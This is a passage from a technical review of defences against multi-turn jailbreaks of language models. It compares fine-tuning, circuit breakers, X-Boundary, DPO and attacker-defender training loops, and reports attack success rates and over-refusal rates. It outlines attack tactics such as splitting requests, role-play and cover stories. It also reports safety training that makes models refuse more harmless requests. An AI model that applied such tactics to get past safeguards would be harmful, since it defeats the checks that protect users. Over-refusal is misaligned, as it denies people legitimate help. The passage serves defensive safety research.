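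On malicious prompts, the average helpfulness of the safe-completion model's safe replies rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of this gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 point, safety education 2 and a concrete alternative 3, so a model that learns to add alternatives is bound to score higher. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, provide a more independent check. On prompts about illicit behaviour, they found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's.

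A developer can also improve refusals without replacing them with partial answers. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers the model towards explanations and constructive alternatives when it refuses, without changing which requests it refuses. It does this at inference time rather than through fine-tuning, but example replies in a training set could follow the same principle. For a plainly harmful request such as turn 5, this seems better than a bare refusal because it gives the user something useful without helping an attacker much.

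Partial answers are harder to get right in an attack dialogue. OpenAI's reward depends on the prompt and one final reply, and its reported tests do not include attackers who plan several turns ahead. A reply at turn 4 can earn a perfect safety score and still supply the last piece of information the attacker needs. To use this reward on attack dialogues, a developer would probably need the safety grader to score each reply together with all the information the assistant has already disclosed.

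## Supervised fine-tuning on attack dialogues

Once an attack dialogue has a safe reply, the simplest way to use it is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SafeMTData and XGuard-Train were both tested this way.

### The loss and its mask

The previous section gave the SFT loss reply by reply. In practice, training software joins both sides of a dialogue into one sequence of N tokens, x₁ to x_N, and averages the loss over tokens:

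L(θ) = − (1/M) Σᵢ mᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights and p is the probability that the model gives to token xᵢ after reading all the tokens before it. Within the assistant's turns, the mask mᵢ is the weight, 1 or 0, of the reply that contains the token. M is the number of tokens with a mask of 1.

The user's messages have a mask of 0, so the model reads the attack without practising how to write one.

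### LoRA and ordinary instruction data

The experiments below on SafeMTData and XGuard-Train use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W, the corrected matrix is

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

where B has r columns, A has r rows, and α sets the size of the correction. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank r is 8, A and B together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. This makes training cheap. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, report that SFT on SafeMTData took about 40 minutes for an 8-billion-parameter model on a single GPU.

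Developers mix the attack dialogues with ordinary instruction data, which pairs everyday requests with helpful answers. If every example ended in a refusal, the model could lower its loss by refusing everything. Further training on a narrow set of examples can also weaken skills such as maths and coding, and ordinary data helps preserve them. Ren and colleagues used two ordinary examples for each attack dialogue, a ratio that requires 3,360 ordinary examples for SafeMTData.

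### The SafeMTData experiment

Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model that already refuses many harmful requests, on the 1,680 dialogues for three epochs (passes through the data). They then attacked the model with ActorBreaker, which had also generated the training dialogues, using different goals, taken from HarmBench. They compared supervised fine-tuning with circuit breakers, a method that trains the model's hidden states instead of its output text.

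| Training method | Safety data | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.0% |
| SFT | Single-turn | Not reported |
| SFT | Multi-turn | 32.0% |
| Circuit breakers | Single-turn | 28.0% |
| Circuit breakers | Multi-turn | 16.5% |

SFT on the dialogues reduced the attack success rate (ASR) by 46 percentage points. The ASR was 54.0% with each of two defences that involve no training: rewording the user's message and adding protective text to the prompt.

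The two circuit-breaker results use the same objective with different data. Adding conversations reduced the ASR from 28.0% to 16.5%. The percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests 200 test goals and a drop from 56 successes to 33, more than chance would easily produce. But the multi-turn version may also have had more training data, because Lu and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Ren's, built their multi-turn circuit-breaker set by adding to the single-turn one. They write in their appendix that they paired the new harmful replies with single-turn queries, but in their main text they describe the queries as coming from SafeMTData. If the appendix is right, and if Ren and colleagues did the same, the model was never trained on the conversations, and the improvement came from the extra harmful replies.

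The two multi-turn results use the same dialogues with different objectives. Circuit breakers had about half the attack success rate of SFT, and Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to a better algorithm. But the two methods learn from different parts of a dialogue, since SFT imitates the refusal and circuit breakers also need the harmful reply.

Without results for SFT on single-turn refusals, it is unclear how much of the 46-point drop came from training on conversations and how much from additional refusal training. Single-turn data alone accounted for 50 of the 61.5 points by which circuit breakers lowered the ASR, so ordinary refusal training could also explain much of the drop under SFT.

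### The XGuard-Train experiments

Rahman and colleagues compared their dataset, XGuard-Train, with SafeMTData. They fine-tuned three versions each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, apparently starting from the pretrained models and not the chat versions. The first version was trained only on Tulu-Mix, a collection of general instruction data, the second on Tulu-Mix plus SafeMTData, and the third on Tulu-Mix plus 14,000 dialogues from XGuard-Train. The training settings were the same for all versions, with LoRA at rank 8 for three epochs.

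The researchers give the mixing ratio as 1:2 and cite the same precedent as Ren and colleagues. They probably used two ordinary examples per attack dialogue, though their wording could mean the reverse. Either way, a fixed ratio implies that the XGuard-Train version had about eight times as much ordinary data as the SafeMTData version, as well as more attack dialogues.

| Model | Added safety data | ASR of X-Teaming | ASR of ActorBreaker | Average |
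|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 80.5% | 44.0% | 62.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SafeMTData | 49.1% | 8.9% | 29.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | XGuard-Train | 22.6% | 18.9% | 20.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 79.2% | 21.4% | 50.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | SafeMTData | 77.4% | 8.8% | 43.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | XGuard-Train | 40.9% | 18.2% | 29.6% |

The paper gives two sets of X-Teaming results for the fine-tuned Llama models. The table above uses the figures from the main text. The paper's results table lists 93.7% for SafeMTData and 52.2% for XGuard-Train, with a note that they come from a larger search of 50 plans, ten turns and five retries. The 80.5% for the model without safety data has no such note, so the lower figures from the main text are probably the fair comparison. The paper's headline claim of a 28.3% improvement is also based on those lower figures. It is the relative drop in the average from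 29.0% to 20.8%, or 8.2 percentage points.

Training on XGuard-Train clearly helped against X-Teaming, the method that generated the dataset. With the larger search, however, X-Teaming still succeeded on more than half of the goals against the Llama model trained on XGuard-Train.

On both models, each dataset worked best against the generator that produced it. Rahman and colleagues suggest that SafeMTData over-optimises for ActorBreaker, but XGuard-Train could also over-optimise for X-Teaming. Their average includes one attack that matches each dataset, but X-Teaming had a much higher ASR to begin with, so a dataset that works against it can lower the average more.

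The training's effect on attacks from the other generator depended on the model. On Llama, SafeMTData reduced X-Teaming's ASR by 31 points, and XGuard-Train reduced ActorBreaker's by 25. On Qwen, the reductions were only 1.8 and 3.2 points. The percentages fit a test of 159 goals, so these reductions amount to about three and five goals and could easily be due to chance. ActorBreaker's ASR on Qwen was already fairly low, but X-Teaming's was 79.2%, so limited room for improvement can't explain both results.

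### Training the hidden states

SFT makes no use of the harmful reply in an attack dialogue. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) propose using that reply to train the model so that its hidden states change when it starts to produce harmful text, which interrupts the output.

The method needs two sets of examples. The erase set contains harmful requests with harmful replies, and the retain set contains ordinary conversations and refusals. Lu and colleagues write the two losses in essentially this form:

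L_erase = average over the erase set of max(0, cos(h(x), h₀(x)))

L_retain = average over the retain set of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖

Here h(x) is the hidden state for example x in the model being trained, and h₀(x) is the hidden state for the same example in a frozen copy of the original. The two models start out identical, so the cosine starts at 1. Training pushes it towards 0, where the new hidden state is at right angles to the old one. Because of the maximum with 0, making the cosine negative doesn't reduce the loss any further. The retain loss is the distance between the two hidden states, so it penalises any change to how the model processes acceptable text.

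During training, weight shifts from the erase loss to the retain loss. At step t, the erase loss has weight α(1 − t/β) and the retain loss has weight αt/β. For Llama-3-8B, Lu and colleagues set α to 10 and β to 300 and trained for 180 steps, so the erase weight fell from 10 to 4 while the retain weight rose from 0 to 6.

Including refusals in the retain set protects the model's existing ability to refuse. Zou and colleagues found that leaving refusals out made the model more robust but less capable.

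Circuit breakers trained only on single requests can still fail in conversation. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that 54.2% of automated Crescendo attacks, covering ten harmful goals, succeeded against the released circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B. The original circuit-breaker paper reported an average success rate of 3.8% for single-turn attacks not used in training. When Lu and colleagues trained their own single-turn version, Crescendo succeeded only 18.0% of the time, so the success rate probably depends on the attack's settings and budget.

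SafeMTData replaces harmful replies with refusals, so Lu and colleagues had to recover the harmful replies before applying the method to it. They sent the dataset's questions to DeepSeek's chat model again and kept the replies that HarmBench's classifier marked as harmful.

#### X-Boundary

Erasing harmful hidden states can also disturb nearby ones. For example, a question about the health effects of a drug may have a hidden state close to that of a request to make it. When Lu and colleagues plotted the hidden states after SFT, circuit breakers and other training methods, they found the states of some sensitive but safe questions mixed in with the harmful ones.

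Their method, X-Boundary, keeps the erase and retain losses and adds a third:

L_separate = average over pairs (r, b) of max(0, cos(h(r), h₀(b)))

In each pair, r is a harmful request with a refusal, and b is a sensitive but safe question with a helpful answer. Minimising the separation loss moves the hidden states for refusals away from those for helpful answers. The loss uses refusals instead of harmful replies because the other two losses already tend to move the hidden states for harmful replies towards those for refusals. It has the same changing weight as the erase loss. The safe examples are up to 500 questions from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound harmful, with answers from GPT-4o.

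The next table gives ActorBreaker's ASR after each kind of training on data derived from SafeMTData. The last two models are distilled reasoning models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

| Model | Undefended | SFT | Circuit breakers | X-Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 58.5% | 19.5% | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.0% | 37.5% | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.0% | 21.0% | 15.5% | 17.5% |
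| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.5% | 52.0% | 23.5% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 83.5% | 44.5% | 77.5% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 79.0% | 59.5% | 54.0% | 43.5% |

Circuit breakers did better than SFT on all four ordinary chat models, but by very different amounts. On Llama-3-8B, they led by only three points, compared with 15.5 in Ren and colleagues' experiment. The circuit-breaker ASR is 16.5% in both papers, so the difference comes mostly from the SFT results. Lu and colleagues trained for one epoch instead of three and used a higher learning rate, which may have affected their SFT results. Their attack was also weaker, with an ASR of 58.5% on the undefended model instead of 78.0%, so comparing the two papers directly is risky.

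Circuit breakers barely worked on the reasoning version of Llama. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may organise their hidden states differently, but they did not test this. X-Boundary had the lowest ASR on both reasoning models. On the chat models it was no more robust than circuit breakers, but it caused less over-refusal.

### Refusal wording and surface cues

SFT rewards the model for matching the exact words of the stored reply, even when other words would be equally safe. Suppose the stored refusal opens with an apology, and the model gives the first token of that apology a probability of 1%. The loss on that token is −log 0.01, or about 4.6, whether the remaining 99% goes to a different way of refusing or to the start of a harmful answer. Training would push the model towards the apology in both cases, although only the second is a safety problem.

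The refusals in SafeMTData may also be worded quite uniformly, because a single model wrote them all. For XGuard-Train, the writer of the safe replies is prompted to explain why the user's last message is unsafe, then refuse. The writer sees the earlier conversation and the harmful goal, but the instruction focuses on the last message. In many attacks, that message is harmful only because of what came before it, so an explanation that mentions only the last message would teach the model the wrong reason to refuse.

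The model can also learn to refuse based on surface cues such as topic or style, because SFT reinforces any feature that predicts a refusal in the training data.

Rahman and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct give mixed evidence on whether fine-tuning on one generator's dialogues protects against other attacks. After fine-tuning on SafeMTData, ActorBreaker's attack success rate (ASR) fell from 79.0% to 21.4%, but X-Teaming's rose from 85.5% to 91.8%. The increase may be chance, but the training didn't help against X-Teaming. These results are consistent with the model having learned to recognise ActorBreaker's style. However, Crescendo's ASR also fell, from 60.0% to 12.0%, so the model must have learned something that applies beyond one generator. Crescendo and ActorBreaker may share some surface features, or Crescendo may be easier to resist.

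*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) offers more direct evidence of a shortcut, though in a different setting. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them process each token. Full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, raised the share of harmless replies to 99% or 100% on three kinds of attack. The researchers then made the fine-tuned model use the original model's routing while it read the prompt, and the share fell to 54–61%.

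This suggests that much of the training had taught the router to avoid unsafe experts without making those experts safe. Some of the improvement survived, since the original model's replies were harmless only 10% to 47% of the time. Forcing a model to use unfamiliar routing could also disrupt it in other ways, but this is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because a training method designed to repair the experts lost at most six points in the same test. The experiment did not use multi-turn dialogues, and LoRA might have a different effect from full fine-tuning.

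Replacing imitation with another objective does not remove surface cues from the data. When Lu and colleagues added multi-turn data to circuit-breaker training on Llama-3-8B, refusals of harmless prompts on one test doubled from 26% to 52%. Adding safe examples can help, but the model may learn their style too. On Qwen2.5-7B, adding safe questions from OR-Bench reduced refusals on OR-Bench's own test from 34.0% to 6.3%, but refusals on XSTest, which uses hand-written questions, fell only from 20.4% to 18.0%. Lu and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to the difference between synthetic and hand-written questions. On Llama-3-8B, the same addition reduced XSTest refusals more, from 23.6% to 14.0%.

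## Preference training on safe and unsafe replies

Preference training takes a safe and a harmful reply to the same attack dialogue and makes the safe one more likely relative to the harmful one. Circuit breakers and X-Boundary also use the harmful reply, but to change the model's hidden states.

### The DPO loss for one pair

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It is a shortcut for a longer procedure, in which developers train a separate reward model on people's preferences and then use reinforcement learning to raise the reward. Let c be the conversation up to and including the user's latest message, s the safe reply and u the unsafe one. The derivation takes five steps:

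1. Suppose a function r(c, y) gives each reply y a reward. Under a common model of preferences, called Bradley–Terry, the probability that a person prefers s to u is σ(r(c, s) − r(c, u)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal rewards give 50%.
2. Reinforcement learning looks for the model p with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from p₀, a frozen copy of the starting model. A number β sets the size of the penalty.
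3. The best such model has a known form: p(y | c) = p₀(y | c) × exp(r(c, y)/β) / Z(c). Here Z(c) scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Solving this for the reward gives r(c, y) = β log[p(y | c)/p₀(y | c)] + β log Z(c).
5. Subtracting the reward of u from the reward of s removes Z(c), which is the same for both replies because they share a conversation.

Putting this difference into the formula from step 1 gives the loss for the pair:

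L = −log σ(m), where m = β log[p(s | c)/p₀(s | c)] − β log[p(u | c)/p₀(u | c)]

The formula no longer contains a reward model. Z(c) is a sum over every possible reply, which nobody could compute, so DPO is practical only because Z(c) cancels out. This happens only if both replies answer the same conversation, so a developer can't pair a refusal from one dialogue with a harmful reply from another.

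The table gives a worked example for an invented pair of replies at turn 4 of the five-turn conversation, with β = 0.4. Log-probabilities are negative, and values closer to zero mean the reply is more likely.

| | log p(s given c) | log p(u given c) | m | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −60 | −40 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Safe reply rises, unsafe reply falls | −58 | −43 | 2 | 0.13 |
| Both replies fall | −62 | −47 | 2 | 0.13 |

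In the second row, the safe reply has gained 2 and the unsafe reply has lost 3, so m = 0.4 × (2 + 3) = 2. The loss has fallen by more than four fifths, but the unsafe reply is still about three million times as likely as the safe one (e^15). This can happen because DPO measures change from the starting model, not which reply the model would now give. The model could still refuse in many other words, but a low loss doesn't prove that it will.

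A smaller β allows more change. With β at 0.1, the same shift would give m = 0.5 and a loss of 0.47, so training would push the two replies apart for longer.

Each pair's gradient is also proportional to σ(−m), which shrinks as m grows, from 0.5 before training to 0.12 in the other two rows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate. Bhardwaj and Poria had similar trouble when they trained Vicuna away from harmful replies.

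#### When both replies become less likely

The third row has the same loss as the second, but the safe reply has become less likely. The lost probability has to go to other replies, and the loss is the same whether those are refusals or harmful answers. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) found that using DPO to teach models to refuse single unsafe requests sometimes moved probability from the preferred refusals to harmful replies. Leaving out the pairs that scored high on a risk measure prevented this shift.

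The models generated those pairs. If the two replies to a prompt were both refusals or both compliant, a reward model chose between them. Some pairs could therefore contain two refusals, and training on them would make a safe reply less likely. Attack dialogues avoid this problem if the judge is accurate, because the rejected reply is always harmful.

### Who writes the two replies

An attack dialogue already contains a rejected reply, the target's harmful answer, so the developer only needs a safe reply for the same point in the conversation. A model usually writes it, often one stronger than the target. In the original recipe, by Rafailov and colleagues, the starting model generates both replies. If such samples aren't available, they suggest first fine-tuning the starting model on the preferred replies to reduce the mismatch between the model and the data.

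The mismatch can matter a great deal for safety, according to Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*. They trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families with DPO. The 10,000 safety prompts were the same each time, but the source of the replies varied:

- **One model:** the target wrote several replies, and a reward model picked the best and the worst.
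- **A pool of models:** six or eleven models wrote replies, and a reward model again picked the best and the worst.
- **A stronger teacher:** GPT-4o or a larger model wrote the preferred reply, and the target wrote the rejected one.

The source of the replies made almost no difference on five tests of general ability. On jailbreak prompts, models trained on their own replies had the lowest attack success rate, models trained on pooled replies had the next lowest, and models trained on replies from stronger teachers had the highest.

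With GPT-4o as the teacher, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, but the attack success rate stayed high. A linear classifier could also separate GPT-4o's replies from the target model's by a wide margin. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to prefer GPT-4o's style instead of safer content. When one model writes both replies, their styles are much the same, so the model being trained mostly can't use style to tell them apart.

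All the prompts were single requests, and each attack success rate came from only 100 samples, so small differences between methods mean little. The warning still applies directly to attack dialogues, where the most convenient way to build a preference pair is the one that did worst.

### Red Queen Guard

Red Queen Guard uses pairs of safe and unsafe replies. Jiang and colleagues took the 11,200 rejected replies from successful attacks on Llama-3.1-70B and had Llama-3.1-405B write the preferred ones. They told the 405B model that the user seemed to want a harmful plan, and asked it to explain why the action was illegal and to refer to the user's occupation or relationship. They then trained models of three sizes with DPO, using LoRA for three epochs.

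| Model | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 50.2% | 0.1% |

The reduction to below 1% claimed in the paper's abstract holds only for the largest model. The starting figure for the smallest model is also doubtful, because it matches the ASR for the older Llama-3-8B in the paper's attack tests, which don't include Llama-3.1-8B.

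These reductions are very large, but they don't contradict Wang and colleagues, because the test dialogues come from the same 40 templates as the training data. A model that had only learned to answer these cover stories in the 405B model's style would pass the test, and the experiment includes no other attack that could reveal this. General ability held up well. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of reasoning questions, fell by at most 0.3 points, and scores on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, changed by less than two points in either direction.

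A further run on the 70B model added 11,512 pairs from HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences about harmless replies. The ASR then fell only to 26.0%, even though the training data still included the Red Queen pairs, so adding more safety pairs doesn't always help. Jiang and colleagues blame inconsistent judgements in HH-RLHF and a conflict between its aims and theirs. Their method of choosing the final model may also have contributed. They kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out training data, and with mixed data half of that loss is unrelated to the attack.

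### MUSE-D: pairs from a search tree

MUSE-D is the training half of MUSE. Yan and colleagues turn the two kinds of point that they store from the search tree into preference pairs:

- **Successful endpoints:** the input is the conversation followed by the original harmful question, and the rejected reply is the target's unsafe answer.
- **High-risk points:** the input is the conversation up to that point, and the rejected reply is whatever the target said there, harmful or not.

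In both cases the preferred reply is a safer rewrite. The rewriting model receives the original harmful question and instructions to stress safety, so that the conversation doesn't lead to an answer.

The model learns something fairly narrow from the endpoint pairs, because the last message in each one states the harmful goal openly. It gets practice with indirect messages only from the high-risk points. According to the paper's introduction, the examples are weighted by their risk scores, but the loss printed in the paper is ordinary DPO with equal weights. The scores only determine which points are included, so MUSE-D uses the same objective as DPO on different data.

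Yan and colleagues trained three models, including Llama-3-8B, which they had attacked to make the data. Each cell below gives the ASR before training, after plain DPO, and after MUSE-D.

| Attack | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 11.0 / 1.0 / 0.0% | 11.0 / 3.5 / 3.0% | 39.0 / 20.0 / 16.5% |
| ActorAttack | 14.0 / 4.0 / 1.0% | 13.0 / 4.5 / 4.0% | 57.0 / 38.5 / 14.5% |
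| MUSE's own attack | 36.0 / 3.5 / 1.5% | 44.5 / 7.0 / 5.5% | 78.5 / 54.5 / 47.5% |

Plain DPO achieved most of the reduction on the two Llama models. The figures are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests 200 test goals, so MUSE-D's lead over DPO on these models is one to six goals per attack. The exception is ActorAttack on Qwen2.5-7B, where MUSE-D's lead was 24 percentage points, or 48 goals. ActorAttack approaches its goal through indirect questions, so training on indirect messages may explain the larger lead. But MUSE-D also had more training pairs if plain DPO used only the endpoints, as the description suggests.

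In the table, training worked much better on the Llama model that had produced the rejected replies than on Qwen2.5-7B, as Wang and colleagues' results would predict. But it worked nearly as well on Llama-3-70B, which had produced none of those replies. The two Llama models probably write in a similar way, so rejected replies from a closely related model may be good enough.

MUSE-D also changed how the models responded to single-message attacks, but the effect varied by attack. PAIR's ASR on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 19.0% to 2.0%, while the ASR of an attack that translates the request into other languages stayed at about 75%.

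### Five methods trained on the same dialogues

Each of these studies uses its own data and attacks, so their results can't show which objective is best. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied several training methods to the same set of dialogues. Five generators, including Crescendo, produced the attacks. The set also included an equal number of benign conversations from UltraChat, matched to the attacks in form and length.

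They compared SFT, DPO, MUSE-D and X-Boundary with MTSA, a preference method that also estimates how safe the rest of the conversation will be. The test replays stored attacks from five sources. The score is the mean share of replies that OpenAI's gpt-5-mini judged safe, so higher is better, unlike with ASR. The last two columns give results on one source, the human-written MHJ attacks.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, mean | Qwen3-8B, mean | Llama-3.1-8B, MHJ | Qwen3-8B, MHJ |
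|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 46.1% | 38.0% | 22.3% |
| SFT | 75.9% | 59.9% | 55.1% | 35.6% |
| DPO | 69.4% | 80.2% | 46.7% | 53.6% |
| MTSA | 69.2% | 84.8% | 47.1% | 70.9% |
| MUSE-D | 67.2% | 85.7% | 45.3% | 61.5% |
| X-Boundary | 86.3% | 64.6% | 52.0% | 27.4% |

The ranking nearly reversed between the two models. On Llama, X-Boundary did best, followed by SFT and then the three preference methods. On Qwen, the preference methods did best and SFT came last. SFT's gains were fairly consistent, at 16 points on Llama and 14 on Qwen, while the preference methods added only 7 to 10 points on Llama but 34 to 40 on Qwen.

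Chance in the choice of test dialogues can't explain this, because the 95% confidence intervals on the means extend less than two points either way. Given these intervals, the preference methods are still hard to tell apart on Llama, as are MTSA and MUSE-D on Qwen. The intervals don't measure how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

#### Other judges

Ma and colleagues scored the same tests with five more judges. SFT beat DPO on Llama and lost to it on Qwen under all of them, so that part of the reversal doesn't depend on the judge, but X-Boundary's lead on Llama does. Averaged over the five sources, X-Boundary gets 78.6% under Llama Guard 3, well below SFT's 88.8%. Under Qwen3Guard, another safety classifier, it gets 59.6%, slightly less than the original model. X-Boundary disrupts harmful output instead of teaching a clear refusal, and the two classifiers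 may classify a reply as unsafe if it starts to comply and then breaks down.

One of the baseline figures for Llama also looks wrong. On the AdvBench goals, gpt-5-mini rated only 54.5% of the original model's replies safe, but four of the five other judges rated those replies safer than those from the SFT, DPO, MTSA and MUSE-D versions. It is hard to see why training against these same kinds of attack would make the model less safe, and nothing similar happens with Qwen. The comparisons between trained versions are therefore more trustworthy than the gains over the original Llama.

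#### Why the ranking might reverse

The preference methods removed a larger share of unsafe replies on Qwen3-8B than on Llama-3.1. DPO eliminated about 63% of them on Qwen and 24% on Llama, whereas SFT eliminated more on Llama (about 40%) than on Qwen (26%). Qwen started with more unsafe replies, but the extra room for improvement can't explain this pattern. The models' starting behaviour could matter in some other way, for instance because Qwen3 can write out its reasoning before it answers and Llama-3.1 doesn't.

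Differences in tuning are a more likely cause. On Llama, Ma and colleagues used the settings that each method's developers had published. On Qwen, those settings left the model practically unchanged, so they adjusted four of the methods:

| Method | Change made for Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|
| DPO | Higher learning rate, and eight epochs |
| MTSA | A target gap between safe and unsafe replies of about 350 instead of about 1, in units of log-probability |
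| MUSE-D | Pairs whose preferred replies were 89% refusals, instead of 32% |
| X-Boundary | An extra set of multi-turn examples, and a rescaled retain loss |

The first three changes all make preference training stronger, but apparently they were never made for Llama, and its DPO results suggest that training hardly changed the model. On new AdvBench goals, attacked by the same five generators as in training, DPO raised the share of safe replies by 7 points on Llama and 31 on Qwen. Refusals of harmless requests on XSTest rose from 10.0% to 10.4% on Llama and from 7.2% to 26.0% on Qwen. DPO can change a Llama model more than that, as the fall from 36.0% to 3.5% in the MUSE experiments shows, although those experiments used an older model and different data.

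X-Boundary's retain loss grows with the size of the hidden states, while its erase loss does not. Ma and colleagues measured that size at 182 on Qwen3 and 10 on Llama-3.1, so on Qwen3 they had to rescale the retain loss to keep it from overwhelming the erase loss. With this rescaling and the extra multi-turn examples, the method worked, but perhaps not well.

The source of the replies is a weaker explanation. In this comparison, each model wrote its own safe replies for SFT, but the description of the DPO pairs doesn't specify who wrote them. If Qwen had trained on its own replies and Llama on another model's, the result would be expected from Wang and colleagues' findings. But their experiments found the same ranking of reply sources in both model families, so pairs built the same way for each model shouldn't favour one over the other.

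#### Who ran the comparison

Ma and colleagues were also testing their own defence, which trains the model to state a decision before it replies, and it outperformed every other method on both models. Several of them had also worked on MultiBreak, one of the five test sources. They disclosed the changes they made for Qwen, without which the other methods would have looked far worse. Still, a team comparing its own method with others has a reason to get the others working but less reason to find their best settings.

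Every method started from the same dialogues, but each turned them into different training examples, and MUSE-D even used a different selection on each model. The shared data therefore isn't enough to support their conclusion that the remaining differences come from the training objective. Separating the effect of the objective from that of tuning would require trying the same range of learning rates and training lengths for every method on both models, then comparing the best version of each.

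## Alternating rounds of attack generation and safety training

XGuard-Train records attacks that worked on three existing models. A model trained on it should resist many of those attacks, but the dataset contains nothing about the weaknesses that remain after training. To find them, a developer can attack the trained model, train it again on whatever succeeds, and repeat:

```
attacker, defender = starting models
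repeat for a set number of rounds:
    draw a batch of seed behaviours and harmless requests
    for each seed behaviour:
        attacker and defender hold a conversation
        judge scores the defender's replies
    train attacker towards messages that led to harmful replies
    train defender towards safe replies to the attacks
        and helpful replies to the harmless requests
return defender
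```

The defender is the target model, which now changes from round to round. Unlike the user in a stored dialogue, a live attacker can also respond to the defender's new safe replies.

### HARM: a single pass

*Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes one pass through most of this loop. The researchers' method, HARM, generated about 128,000 test questions from a detailed list of risks, and they tested several models on 24,250 of them. Zephyr-7B-beta, an open chat model, gave 3,808 answers that GPT-3.5 rated below 3 on a five-point safety scale. The researchers used these as the rejected replies in preference pairs and had GPT-3.5 write the preferred ones.

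Zephyr's developers had trained it with SFT and then DPO. Zhang and colleagues repeated the DPO stage with their pairs added to the original 62,000. (They call this about 5% more data, though the counts give 6%.)

The added examples were all single questions, but the test was a five-turn conversation. The attacker was a Llama-2 model fine-tuned to predict the user's messages, instead of the assistant's, in 38,961 conversations where people had tried to provoke harmful replies. The original Zephyr's average safety score fell over the first few turns and then partly recovered. After training on the new data, the model's scores were higher overall but fell steadily from turn to turn.

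It also made the model refuse more safe prompts. On the 250 in XSTest, false refusals rose from seven (2.8%) to 40 (16.0%). This nearly sixfold increase is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' claim that the training doesn't lead to exaggerated safety, though they point out that GPT-4 refused 13.2%.

### MTSA: three rounds with a learning attacker

*MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained an attacker and a defender over several rounds. The researchers first taught the attacker to write a short assessment of the conversation and decide what to try next before each message. The defender receives only the message. The example dialogues present a harmful purpose as its opposite, split up the request, use role-play, or mix these tactics. From 400 synthetic dialogues, the researchers kept the 100 least similar ones and fine-tuned the attacker, Zephyr-7B-beta, on them. This subset gave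 the best balance of harmfulness and variety after a trial round.

Each round then uses 600 attack goals and 1,000 harmless prompts:

1. The attacker and defender talk for up to five turns per goal.
2. At turns where the defender replied harmfully, the pipeline collects alternative replies. In the first round it gets them by prompting for a safer rewrite, and later by sampling the defender again.
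3. The conversation continues separately from each alternative to the end.
4. A reward model scores each finished conversation for safety and helpfulness, and the best and worst give a pair of replies.
5. The defender trains on these pairs. The attacker trains with DPO on pairs of its own messages, which a safety classifier and a measure of variety have scored.

#### Crediting a reply with what happens later

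In step 4, the score for a reply comes from the end of the conversation. Let c be the conversation so far, y and y′ two possible replies, and R and R′ the scores of the conversations that followed them. The defender's loss is

L = [m − (R − R′)]²

Here m is the same quantity as in DPO: how much more the log-probability of y has risen than that of y′ since the start of the round, multiplied by β. (The paper writes 1/η for β. Its printed formula squares only the difference in rewards, but the text describes a least-squares problem, so the square must cover the whole bracket.)

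Suppose both replies at turn 3 look harmless, but y′ includes a detail the attacker exploits at turn 5. The conversation after y scores 0.9 and the one after y′ scores 0.3, so the target for m is 0.6. Before training, m is 0 and the loss is 0.36. With β at 0.1, raising the log-probability of y by 2 and lowering that of y′ by 1 gives m = 0.3 and a loss of 0.09. The loss reaches zero when the log-probability of y has risen by 6 relative to that of y′, and it increases again beyond that point, whereas the DPO loss would keep falling.

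A judge that read only turn 3 might have scored the two replies equally. Judging replies by how the conversation continues is noisy, though, because the continuation depends partly on chance. If conversations end harmfully 30% of the time after y and 50% of the time after y′, comparing one continuation of each will favour the wrong reply 15% of the time and produce a tie another 50%. Guo and colleagues accept this noise because they consider the usual alternative, a second model that predicts future reward, unreliable in conversations.

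#### Results by round

The researchers ran three rounds on Zephyr-7B-beta and on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table gives the ASR before training and after each round. "Final attacker" is the attacker after round three, which they used to test every version of the defender.

| Defender | Attack | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | Final attacker | 74.5% | 42.5% | 30.5% | 23.5% |
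| Llama-2 | Final attacker | 50.5% | 32.0% | 27.5% | 24.0% |
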